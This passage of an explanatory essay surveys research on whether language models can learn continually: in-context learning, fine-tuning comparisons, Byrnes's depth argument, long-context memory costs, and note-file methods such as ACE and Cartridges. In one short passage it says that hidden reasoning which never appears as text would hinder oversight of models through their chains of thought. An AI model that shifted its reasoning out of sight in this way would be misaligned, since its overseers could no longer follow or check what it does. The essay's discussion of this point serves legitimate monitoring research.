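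The same formula limits what the model can learn from its context. The examples also fit the rule "two to the power of the input", which gives 8 for the input 3. If this rule has a prior of zero, its probability stays at zero whatever the prompt contains, since zero times anything is zero. The model will answer 6 with complete confidence. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) uses this reasoning to explain its experiments on tasks absent from training. The model picks the training task that best fits the prompt and refines its predictions within that task.

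This bears on the demanding sense of "cannot learn online", in which a model cannot form new concepts after training. The assistant already had the hypothesis of a year that starts in April, but it might have no hypothesis that matches a wholly new way of thinking about the world. Still, nobody can list the hypotheses that a large language model learned in training, so it is hard to know which ones it lacks, and it may well have ones that combine familiar ideas in new ways. Xie and colleagues' proof also covers prompts that look different from the training documents, as long as the model has learned the underlying concept.

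Evidence from real models also counts against the Bayesian account. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested one consequence of the account. Suppose a model predicts the next result in a series where the order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses. If it samples a result from its own prediction and adds it to the prompt, it gains no outside information, so its prediction should on average stay the same. Falck and colleagues found that language models violate this condition and that the models' uncertainty does not shrink with more data as Bayes' rule requires, and they conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

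Theorists still defend the account in idealised settings. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives limits on a model's error from the number and length of its training prompts, and attributes part of the error in use to uncertainty about which task the prompt sets. A proof about idealised settings cannot refute Falck and colleagues' measurements. It is safer to treat Bayes' rule as a rough guide to what language models infer from a prompt, and the limit as a warning about unfamiliar tasks, though no one has yet measured that limit precisely in the largest models.

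### Context against fine-tuning

Although context can act like a change to the weights, a model can learn very different things from a document depending on whether it reads the document in its context or trains on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two routes using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They invented facts that could not have been in the model's training data, mostly by replacing real words with nonsense. One group of sentences had the form "femp are more dangerous than glon". A set of 2,200 short articles described 110 categories of animals and objects, with the structure of real biology but invented names.

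They then either fine-tuned the model on these documents or put them in its context window, and asked it about facts that the documents implied but did not state. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because some facts were repeated and the model confused facts in longer contexts.

| What the model had to infer | After fine-tuning | With the documents in context |
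|---|---|---|
| A fictional celebrity's name from a description, after seeing only names followed by descriptions | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| "Glon are less dangerous than femp" from the reverse statement | Worse | Somewhat better |
| The conclusion of a two-step argument | Above chance | Much better |
| Reversed and combined facts about the invented categories | Above chance | Clearly better |
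| Facts about a category when the documents gave only its parent category | Poor | Hardly any better |

The celebrity result is striking because the model had only four names to choose from, so guessing would have scored about 25 per cent. Fine-tuning had made it prefer names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. A model trained on the statement "A is B" may be unable to answer "What is B?"

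This finding complicates the case for updating a model's weights during use. In most of these tests, learning from context was more flexible than fine-tuning, even though it disappears at the end of the session. A model fine-tuned on "our first quarter starts in April" might repeat the sentence perfectly and still give the wrong answer when asked which quarter contains May.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve fine-tuning. They had a model read the documents in its context and write out what followed from them, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. With this addition, fine-tuning often equalled or beat learning in context. The documents already contained the information, but training on the original sentences had not made it available to the model. They tested only one model, and they warn that the nonsense words may have affected the results.

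Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, repeated some of the tests on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that written-out inferences helped with the facts they covered but not with a second set of invented facts. Training the model to reason at length before it answered worked better and also helped with the second set. On two-step arguments, the model did about as well from its weights as with all the documents in context.

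Reversed facts remained difficult. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed on them even with 16 attempts. The reasoning model did better by trial and error. Asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, it recalled one celebrity after another and checked each against the description. This works only if the right name comes up and the model remembers that person's description correctly, so it still did much worse than with the documents in context. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that the transformer architecture and training on next-token prediction both cause the difficulty. They suggest work on new architectures and training objectives, which gives some support to the argument's conclusion but does not show that the architecture has to change.

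Fine-tuning did better in a different kind of test. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models, with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights, artificial languages whose sentences are strings of symbols. The models saw sample strings but no explanation of the grammar. They then had to give grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single mistake. A score of 0.5 amounts to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

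With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in context, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. The larger number of examples explains some of this gap, but fine-tuning usually did better with equal numbers too. Three models of about 7 billion weights came close to it in context. Training repeatedly on the same strings helped fine-tuning, but repeating them in the context made the models worse. When Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar's rules after the learning phase, the two methods did about equally well, and both handled only the language closest to the original.

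The two sets of experiments test different abilities. Lampinen and colleagues' model received facts in plain sentences and had to reason with them, which it could do in context with abilities it already had. Ghosh and colleagues' models had to infer an unfamiliar grammar from many unexplained examples. Learning a job involves both. A company can write down when its financial year begins, but Patel's editors learned much of his taste over many episodes without it ever being written down, which seems closer to learning the grammar. Ghosh and colleagues did not test models with more than 13 billion weights or models trained to follow instructions, so a larger model with thousands of examples in its context might do considerably better.

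Even then, the model would keep what it learned only while the examples stayed in its context. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* acknowledges that language models often learn a new task well in context, but finds no universal method for carrying that knowledge into later tasks.

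## Is there a limit to what a transformer can learn in its context?

If a context window were endless and nobody ever closed the session, the model would never lose Monday's correction, and premise 3 would need support other than forgetting. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote the LessWrong essay separating knowledge from information, thinks such support exists. He argued in 2026 that a transformer with fixed weights can't build much new understanding in its context, however long the context is. He claims that a model can work fluently with a set of concepts only if nearly all of them are already in its weights.

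Byrnes imagines a data centre full of geniuses, sealed off from the world for the equivalent of 100 years. The geniuses would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He thinks language models with very long context windows would not. He allows that the models might match the geniuses over a single minute, because people can't learn much in a minute either.

### Imitating a program that learns

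One of Byrnes's thought experiments uses a deep Q-network, a type of program from 2013 that learns to play Atari games by trial and error. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The network estimates how much future reward each move will bring and usually picks the move with the highest estimate. If Q(s, a) is the estimate for move a in situation s, each update works roughly like this:

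Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the moves a′ available there. The number α sets the size of the update, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The network changes its estimates by adjusting its weights.

Suppose situations A, B and C always occur in that order, and a brick breaks after C, giving a reward of 1. Let α and γ be 1, and let all estimates start at 0. In the first game, only C's estimate rises to 1, because the updates for A and B use the next situation's estimate, which is still 0. B's estimate rises in the second game and A's in the third. Each update needs the result of an earlier one, and a full training run has millions of updates.

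Now suppose developers train a transformer to predict each next move in a record of the network's play, from random to skilled, then freeze its weights and let it play on. A deep Q-network that kept running could go on finding better strategies. Byrnes doesn't think the transformer would keep improving over the next 10 million moves until it used strategies that weren't in the record, even if its context window held all 10 million moves.

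Byrnes's reason is that a transformer can imitate only what it can compute. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search through all possible programs, find the deep Q-network's learning algorithm and run it. Training a transformer finds only the forward pass that comes closest to doing this. That forward pass would have to use activations alone to reproduce millions of changes to the weights of a different network. In the Bayesian terms of the previous section, he thinks the right hypothesis lies far outside the set that the model can consider. He accepts von Oswald and colleagues' finding that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight updates. But he argues that the only practical way to find out where millions of steps lead is to run them with code that actually changes the weights, in which case the transformer is no longer imitating a learner, because the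 code does the learning.

Byrnes makes a similar argument about a person called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how Joe changes during that month well enough to also imitate someone who spends years building a field that is missing from the training data.

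The small example with A, B and C also shows how this argument could fail. Anyone who watched the first game could see that A leads to a reward and immediately give A a value of 1. An imitator doesn't have to copy every update if there is a quicker way to the same result. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, who study which computations have to happen in sequence, point out that people use whatever shortcuts a task allows, and that only the part left over is irreducible. Byrnes's argument requires that part to be large for learning. That is plausible for millions of updates to a big network, but he states it as a strong belief and doesn't prove it.

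### Linear algebra from a textbook

Another of his thought experiments is closer to how people use language models. Developers remove linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that builds on it from the training data. They train a model from scratch on the remaining text, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, or take the subject further.

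Most sentences in such a book connect one unfamiliar concept with another. To a reader who doesn't know what a matrix or a row operation is, a sentence about both is "gobbledygook". The model must make enough sense of the books in a single forward pass to write the first token of its notes. It begins the next pass with the same weights, so the books are just as unfamiliar as before, and Byrnes thinks the notes are too.

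A human student with the same books might need months, but she changes as she reads. Eventually she understands the sentence and her own notes on it. If she could send those notes back to herself on the first day, they wouldn't help much, because she would still need weeks to learn the concepts.

Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes described it, so he relies on indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data. Models do best on self-contained tasks that people have done many times, and are more likely to fail in private codebases full of unusual, interlocking parts. Some people who do very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts. This evidence fits his view but has other explanations. Good training data would be worth buying even if models learned very well from context, and a model may fail in a private codebase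 because nobody has shown it the right file. Reports of what models can't do also go out of date quickly.

One commenter worried that, ten years earlier, the same argument would have seemed to rule out programming tasks that take an expert eight hours and involve getting to know new code. Byrnes replied that a model can do these tasks without learning, because someone who had read code day and night for 100 years could do them by recombining what they already knew. This reply defends his claim but makes it hard to test, since almost any success in a familiar field could count as recombination. A fair test has to use concepts that were withheld from the model's training.

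### How many steps fit into one forward pass

Behind both thought experiments is a fact about transformers that Byrnes's critics accept. Write h(t, ℓ) for the activations of token t after layer ℓ. Each layer computes them from the output of the layer below:

h(t, ℓ) = f( h(1, ℓ−1), h(2, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1) )

Within a forward pass, information can move to later tokens and higher layers but never to lower layers. If the model computes something about the 12th token at layer 7, layer 8 can use it for the 72nd token, but layer 4 can't, even though that token comes later.

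This limits how many new ideas a model can build on top of one another. Eigenvectors are vectors that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning them off their line. To understand them, a reader must first learn what a matrix is, and then how it multiplies a vector. Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs ten layers to grasp each new concept once it has grasped the ones below it. "Matrix" is then ready at layer 10, multiplication at layer 20 and eigenvectors at layer 30, and a network of 100 layers has none left after ten concepts. A longer textbook adds tokens but no layers. A student who learned what a matrix is on page 10 brings that knowledge to page 300, whereas the model starts every token on page 300 at layer 1. Concepts already in the weights take far fewer layers, because the model doesn't have to construct them first.

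Developers accept this limit because it makes training fast. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at the same time. In a recurrent network, an older design, each token's computation depends on the result of the previous one, which makes the number of sequential steps grow with the length of the text but also makes training slower.

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, has a formal version of the limit. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. The circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1, and their size may grow only polynomially with input length. According to Liu and colleagues, a model that answers in a single forward pass is in effect such a circuit, so it can solve only TC⁰ problems, no matter how wide its layers are.

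In one problem, a ball starts under one of five cups, and a model must find it after a long list of swaps. Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved it, that no TC⁰ circuit can do this for lists of every length. The problem becomes easy for a model that can write down the ball's position after each swap, because each step then needs only the last position and one swap. Written reasoning of this kind is called a chain of thought. Each new token feeds a result from the top of the network back in at the bottom. With L layers and T written tokens, the longest possible chain of computation grows from L steps to about T × L, so 100 layers and 10,000 tokens allow about a million steps instead of 100.

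The TC⁰ result may be less limiting in practice than it sounds. It applies when inputs grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, but a real network may have enough layers for any input it will receive. *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer* shows that, with the right formulation, n attention layers can follow a chain of about 2ⁿ references instead of n. Suppose that token 8 refers to token 7, token 7 to token 6, and so on down to token 0. In the first layer, every token copies the reference of the token it points to, so token 8 now points to token 6. Token 6 now points to token 4, so the second layer points token 8 to token 4, and the third points it to token 0, eight links from where it started.

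The same trick works for the cups, because two swaps combine into the same rearrangement wherever the ball is. The model can combine neighbouring swaps, then combine the results, and get through about 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. Textbook chapters don't combine so easily. It is hard to see how a model could learn the chapter on eigenvectors before it knew what a matrix was, and put the two together afterwards. So although a model can sometimes chain more steps than it has layers, the shortcut probably helps least on tasks like Byrnes's example.

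### Can written notes do the work of new weights?

The best reply in the comments came from Alex, who agrees that current models are bad at continual learning and would fail the linear algebra test, but thinks further scaling could plausibly fix this. A model can spread its learning over several passes by writing. It might work out what a matrix is at a high layer, explain the idea in plain words, and read the explanation in later passes. The activations for the full stop at the end of the explanation could then hold a rich summary of the new concept, which later tokens could attend to through the KV cache. Alex argues that, for the next token, a changed cache isn't much different in principle from changed weights. The previous section described a mathematical version of this idea.

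Byrnes answers that the notes are only more text. The textbooks and notes together form what he calls an "extended textbook", and the model still has only one forward pass to read it and produce a useful next token. The original books presumably already explain that a matrix can represent a transformation, so a note repeating this adds nothing. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra, and that 10,000 passes with a chain of thought are no better than one.

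Another commenter pointed to a difficulty with the KV cache. An entry at a given layer contains only the processing done by the layers below it, so the first layer's entries hold little more than the tokens themselves. Entries that reflect more processing are in the higher layers, and only the higher layers of later tokens can use them. The model can return a result from those layers to the bottom of the network only by turning it into tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the activations that produced it consist of thousands of numbers. Alex accepted this description but thought that models might manage despite the bottleneck.

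He suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, for example by using analogies to concepts it has already learned. If one explanation didn't help, the model could detect this and try another. He conceded that training this skill would be inefficient and that developers might need learning algorithms designed for the purpose. He added that human progress in linear algebra was also slow and messy.

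The two largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about how much a model has to understand in a single pass. In the cup game, each pass handles one swap, so the model never has to grasp the whole list at once. If a model could learn a concept in steps that small, it would never need to understand eigenvectors all at once. Byrnes partly anticipates this. He grants that a language model could emulate any computer program token by token, but says it would do so without understanding the program, and he considers this an unrealistic route to new science. That view is reasonable, but it concerns efficiency. The depth of the network limits what a model can do per token, and nobody has shown that it also limits what the model can learn over a million tokens.

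If the bottleneck is the real problem, a modest design change might remove it. One participant proposed letting the first layer use the final layer's activations from the previous token, then asked why a chain of thought couldn't do the same job. Such a change would allow much longer reasoning that never appears as text, which worries people who monitor models by reading their chains of thought. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a rough measure, based on earlier work at Google DeepMind, of how much serial reasoning a model can do without putting it into words.

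Alex also doubts that most of the work needs learning as deep as the linear algebra test. Fields such as statistics and machine learning already have well-developed concepts, and he thinks a lot of progress in AI research would need few new ones. The jobs in the earlier sections also need few new concepts. The sales assistant needs one fact about a financial year, and the biologist's helper needs to recognise a cell on an unusual slide. Even if Byrnes is right about new sciences, he has not shown that context is inadequate for ordinary office work. His argument supports premise 3 only if premise 2 requires being able to build a new field of knowledge.

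### Have transformers learned how to learn?

Some researchers claim to have done roughly what Byrnes says can't be done. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of reinforcement learning agents improving over time, a method they called algorithm distillation. They reported that the transformer could then improve at new tasks within its context, without any change to its weights.

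Byrnes considers the paper misleading. He thinks researchers in this area confuse learning a skill from a teacher with learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game boss can copy the winning strategy and win on the second attempt, without having become a better learner. If the new tasks closely resemble the training tasks, a model may need only a simple habit, such as searching a room and returning to the spot where a reward appeared.

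Byrnes proposes stopping the record while the teacher is still improving, training the transformer on that part alone, and seeing whether it goes on to find better strategies than any in the record. A deep Q-network would do so if it kept running. He finds it suspicious that the papers he read don't report this experiment, which he thinks would be easy.

A commenter offered Generally Learning Agents (GLA), a later method in the same line, as a counterexample, but withdrew a claim about one graph. The student's score in that graph rose far above its teacher's, and the commenter had taken this to mean that the student had surpassed its training data. But the graph covered only 31 of the teacher's episodes. The commenter came to agree that the student had probably trained on a much longer record, in which the teacher also became good.

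The same commenter also named OmniRL, which trains on automatically generated tasks and then adapts to quite different ones, so it better answers the complaint about similar tasks. By the commenter's own account, though, it did not beat decent agents trained specifically for those tasks, and it works only where the situations and actions form a list of separate options.

Another participant had a small success training a recurrent network to imitate an algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network trained on runs of 50 choices and kept learning correctly up to the hundredth. The algorithm only has to remember how often it has tried each machine and how much it won on average, which easily fits into a network's activations, whereas a deep Q-network stores what it has learned in the weights of an entire network. The result shows that a network with fixed weights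 can continue a simple learning process for longer than it did in training, but it is little evidence about the complicated kind that Byrnes has in mind.

### A model from 1930 tries to write Python

The closest thing to the linear algebra experiment is talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) asked whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from examples in its context. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, which includes code, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation.

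Levine and colleagues tested several pairs of old-text and modern models of increasing scale on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each prompt included randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Levine and colleagues show the exact rates only in a chart whose axis ends at 25 per cent, so even the best modern model apparently solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. Every correct program the old-text models wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a slight change to an example.

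In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but 100 attempts leave a lot of room for luck. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is:

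1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If p is 1 per cent, this comes to about 63 per cent, so a model that usually gets the decoder wrong could still receive credit for it.

In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) says that a clever person from the 1930s could easily learn Python, but concludes that talkie can't, "not really". He adds that the published tests are far from thorough. He also asked talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic, a connection that the engineer Claude Shannon made in the late 1930s, and talkie's answer was no. Sloan considers the question unfair because talkie hasn't been trained in long reasoning, which lets a model develop an idea, check it and try again.

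That is also the main reason the Python test does little to settle the dispute between Byrnes and Alex. Alex's proposal depends on a model that has learned to write useful explanations for itself and return to them, and talkie never had that training. Byrnes would predict its failure, but Alex also expects today's models to fail. The model also had only a handful of functions to learn from, and no textbook.

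Its successes aren't strong evidence against Byrnes either. Addition, subtraction and secret codes were all familiar in 1930, and copying the form of a Python function doesn't require learning many new concepts that build on one another.

The many errors in talkie's training text, which came from scanned pages, were another handicap. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Their filter also missed some later material, since talkie had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks could spoil a test whose subject must be new to the model. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were planning a model at the level of GPT-3 and estimated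 that they could collect enough old text to train one comparable to the original ChatGPT.

A better test would use a larger model with reasoning training, withhold a whole subject from its training, and supply good textbooks on that subject. The questions would require anywhere from one new concept to a long chain of them. If Byrnes is right, the model should do much worse as the chains get longer, and extra time to write notes should hardly help. Alex's proposal implies that a model trained to explain things to itself should get further the more it writes.

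## Can long contexts, notes and memory files replace lasting learning?

In February 2026, Patel asked Dario Amodei when an AI system would match a video editor who had spent six months learning what the host and the audience liked. Amodei doubted this needed a new kind of learning. A new programmer might take six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context window and start work. He called in-context learning a slightly weaker and shorter-lived version of learning on the job. A million tokens would already take a person days or weeks to read, and he saw only engineering obstacles to longer windows. He thought training in advance and learning in context might be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't certain. Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

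Patel objected that programming is a special case because the code is a written memory of the work. In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he describes the more general proposal that if employees take about six months to become productive, perhaps developers could fit those six months into the context window. If that worked, Premise 3 would be false for many jobs.

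### How much memory would six months take?

Suppose that an employee works 125 eight-hour days in six months, or 1,000 hours, and spends all of it reading, writing or listening at 150 words a minute, about the speed of speech. Three words make roughly four tokens, so this comes to 200 tokens a minute:

1,000 hours × 60 minutes × 200 tokens = 12 million tokens

In the interview, Patel mentioned 10 million and 100 million tokens. Images could account for most of the difference, since one screenshot a minute, at 1,000 tokens each, would add 60 million.

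The model has to store keys and values for all these tokens in its KV cache. Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers. Each layer has eight key-value heads, which are parts of the attention layer with their own keys and values. A key or a value consists of 128 numbers per head, and each number takes up two bytes. The cache for one token is therefore:

2 (key and value) × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

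The last column of this table uses the figure for a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Tokens in context | Cache at 0.33 MB per token | Cache at 890 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 330 GB | 0.9 GB |
| 12 million (six months of text) | 3.9 TB | 11 GB |
| 72 million (with screenshots) | 24 TB | 64 GB |

Llama's weights take up 140 GB, so the cache outgrows them after about 430,000 tokens. All customers can share one copy of the weights, but each employee's six months would need a separate cache. A single 3.9 TB cache would fill the memory of about 50 H100 chips, which hold 80 GB each. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), a position paper from a company that runs models for other businesses, concludes from the cache's growth that a system can learn continuously only if it moves information from tokens into weights.

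### Smaller caches

Newer designs can store long contexts in much less memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model in which some attention layers merge the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry, using a weighted sum whose weights the model learned to set in training. For each later token, a small scoring component picks the cached entries that match best, and the layer reads only those. Other layers merge much larger groups of tokens and read every entry. All of these layers also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. According to vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, merging shrinks the cache by a factor of 4 to 128, and using one set of numbers as both key and value halves it again. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2 per cent of the size it would be in a common design with eight key-value heads.

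*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduces the cache further by sharing entries between several layers and storing them with four bits per number. The cache takes up 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model, not counting the uncompressed recent tokens, which take up a fixed amount of room. Reading a long context also takes less computation than it used to. Going from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter.

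At 890 bytes per token, a 40-year career of text would take up about 0.85 TB, less than a quarter of what Llama 3 70B would need for six months. Memory is therefore no longer a good reason to think that one employee's experience can't fit. These larger figures are extrapolations, though, because V4.1-Flash accepts at most a million tokens. The model also cannot exactly separate tokens that compression has merged, and an entry that the scoring component does not select has no effect on the layer's output.

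Patel argues in his essay that a cache can't keep growing as a model learns from more and more users, and his objection still holds for a plan that ambitious. Six months of text from a million employees would need a cache of about 11 million GB even at DeepSeek's rate, and the model would have to search all of it for every new token.

### What happens as the window fills

A model may accept a long text and still use it badly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens because models can't find the relevant passage. They took short problems and inserted irrelevant essays between the facts and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy out the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of text, Llama-3.1-8B copied them perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems,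 yet its accuracy in answering the problems was 24.2 per cent lower than on the short versions.

Accuracy still fell when Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space. In one example, a model had to find x3, given that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. It answered 146 when the problem was short. With 25,000 spaces in the middle, it wrote that x2 equals 100 and then, three lines later, that it didn't have the value of x2. Accuracy fell even when they blocked attention to the filler, so that the only remaining difference was the greater distance between the facts and the question.

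The tested models dated from 2023 and 2024, and the effect on the stronger ones varied by model and task. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 7 points lower on school mathematics but no lower on adding up variables, while Gemini scored 6.2 points higher on the same mathematics.

A larger comparison, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), tested 26 models on questions about documents. As the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents didn't contain. GLM 4.5 Air's rate, for instance, rose from 3.4 to 12.4 per cent. One model did not get worse, so the decline may not be inevitable.

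Amodei's explanation is that developers may train a model on short contexts and then offer it to customers with long ones. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives a similar explanation, called shallow long-context adaptation. In its tests, the F1 score, which measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, fell from about 0.55 to 0.3 once the text passed a certain length. If training length is the cause, longer training examples should help, but Patel pointed out that developers would then get fewer examples from the same number of tokens. Twelve billion tokens make 375,000 examples of 32,000 tokens each, but only 1,000 examples that each cover six months' work. Developers would also have to find a thousand complete records of somebody doing a job well for six months.

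DeepSeek reports that its largest V4 model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million tokens of context, so developers are making progress on long contexts. But finding and combining facts in a long text falls far short of learning a job as Patel's editors did. A longer window also doesn't answer Byrnes's argument about depth, because it adds no layers to the network.

### Summaries, searches and notes

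Most systems don't try to keep everything. They store a smaller record and give some of it back to the model later.

| Method | What the model gets later | What it may lose | Who or what chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of the earlier context | Details that seemed unimportant at the time | The model that writes the summary |
| Retrieval | Stored passages that match the request | Passages that the search misses | The search software |
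| Note files | Notes from earlier sessions | Anything nobody wrote down | The model or the user |
| Skill files | Instructions for the task at hand | Skills that are hard to put into words | The author, then the model that opens the file |

Compaction replaces a long context with a summary so that the model can keep working. The usual technique, according to Baseten, is to ask the model to summarise the conversation. An employee's 12 million tokens would fill a million-token window 12 times, so a fact from the first day would have to survive at least 11 summaries. If each summary had a 95 per cent chance of keeping the fact, the chance that it lasted would be 0.95¹¹, or about 57 per cent. With a 200,000-token window, it would have to survive 59 summaries, and the chance would be about 5 per cent.

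Developers also write rules about what to discard. DeepSeek's V3.2 discarded the model's written reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so on long tasks the model had to work out again where it was in the task. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps the reasoning throughout a task that involves tools but still discards it in ordinary conversation.

Retrieval leaves the full record outside the context. In a common version, software cuts documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with a new request and gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest. This would probably solve the sales assistant's problem, because Tuesday's request and Monday's correction both mention the first quarter. It would work less well for learning an editor's taste, because a remark in March about a joke that fell flat may have no words or subject in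 common with the June transcript where it applies. Retrieving more passages does not always help. Du and colleagues note that performance often levels off or falls as software adds documents.

Note files are short texts that software loads at the start of every session. ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, saved brief statements about the user, and in 2025 OpenAI let it draw on past conversations too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads a file of instructions about the project. A skill file holds instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with pieces of code. The model starts with only a short description of each skill and opens the file if a task requires it, so a large collection takes up little of the context window.

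A model can use notes like these to keep track of a fact, such as that a financial year starts in April, but they are not enough for every skill if Patel is right that people can't learn the saxophone from written instructions alone.

### Notes that improve with use

A model that maintains its own notes can also ruin them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps such as email. The agent used an earlier method in which a model rewrites all the notes after each task. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved with no notes.

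Zhang and colleagues' own method, ACE, updates its file item by item and never rewrites the whole thing. The file, called a playbook, is a list of separate items. Each contains a strategy, a fact or a common mistake, along with a count of how often it has helped or done harm. A "generator" attempts a task and marks the items that were useful or misleading. A "reflector" examines the attempt for lessons, and a "curator" turns the lessons into a few new or corrected items. Ordinary code adds these to the list and removes near-duplicates. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, filled all three roles, so the agent was not learning from a stronger teacher.

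The agent's average score on AppWorld rose from 42.4 to 56.1 per cent as it worked through the test tasks. It was not given the right answers, but it could learn from seeing whether its code had run. In another test, Zhang and colleagues filled the context with as many solved training tasks as would fit. This raised the score only to 46.0 per cent, whereas a playbook built from the training tasks raised it to 59.4. This weakens the case for simply keeping six months of work in the context window. Even if the whole record fits, a model may do better with notes on the lessons from it.

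ACE needs reliable feedback, however. On a task of labelling terms in financial documents, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7 per cent without a playbook. With ACE, it scored 76.7 per cent if the reflector received the correct answer after each question, but only 67.3 per cent if it didn't, probably because wrong lessons had entered the playbook. People can at least read the playbook and delete a bad item. Caching also reduces the cost of ACE's long prompts. In a trial with GPT-5.1, 91.8 per cent of the input tokens came from a cache, which cut the price of the input by 82.6 per cent.

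Zhang and colleagues designed ACE's procedure by hand. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets agents revise both the notes and the procedure for building them, and reports better results than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts. Its notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. Even the longest were less than 1 per cent of the 12 million tokens in the office example.

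### Training a cache in advance

Playbooks store lessons as text, which the model has to process into keys and values. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, instead train the keys and values directly. They freeze the model's weights and create a cache only as large as the one for a short prompt. They then train this cache until the model answers questions about a long document as if it had the document in its context. Users who ask about the document later load the trained cache, called a Cartridge, in place of the text.

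Eyuboglu and colleagues first trained Z to predict the document's own words. The resulting Cartridge reproduced the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but it was bad at other kinds of questions. Lampinen and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned a model on plain documents. So Eyuboglu and colleagues had the model read short passages and write questions and answers about them. They then adjusted Z to minimise:

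Σ KL( p(next token | passage, conversation) ‖ p(next token | Z, conversation) )

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first set comes from the model with the passage in its context, and the second from the same model with only the Cartridge. This is a form of distillation in which the model is its own teacher.

Across several tests, Cartridges trained this way matched the quality of having the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory on average. They also worked for documents too long for the window. A Llama model with a 128,000-token window used a Cartridge trained on a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, to translate from Kalamang into English. It did clearly better than the same model with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context, and about as well as the model with a 60,000-token version that people had cut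 down to the material relevant to translation.

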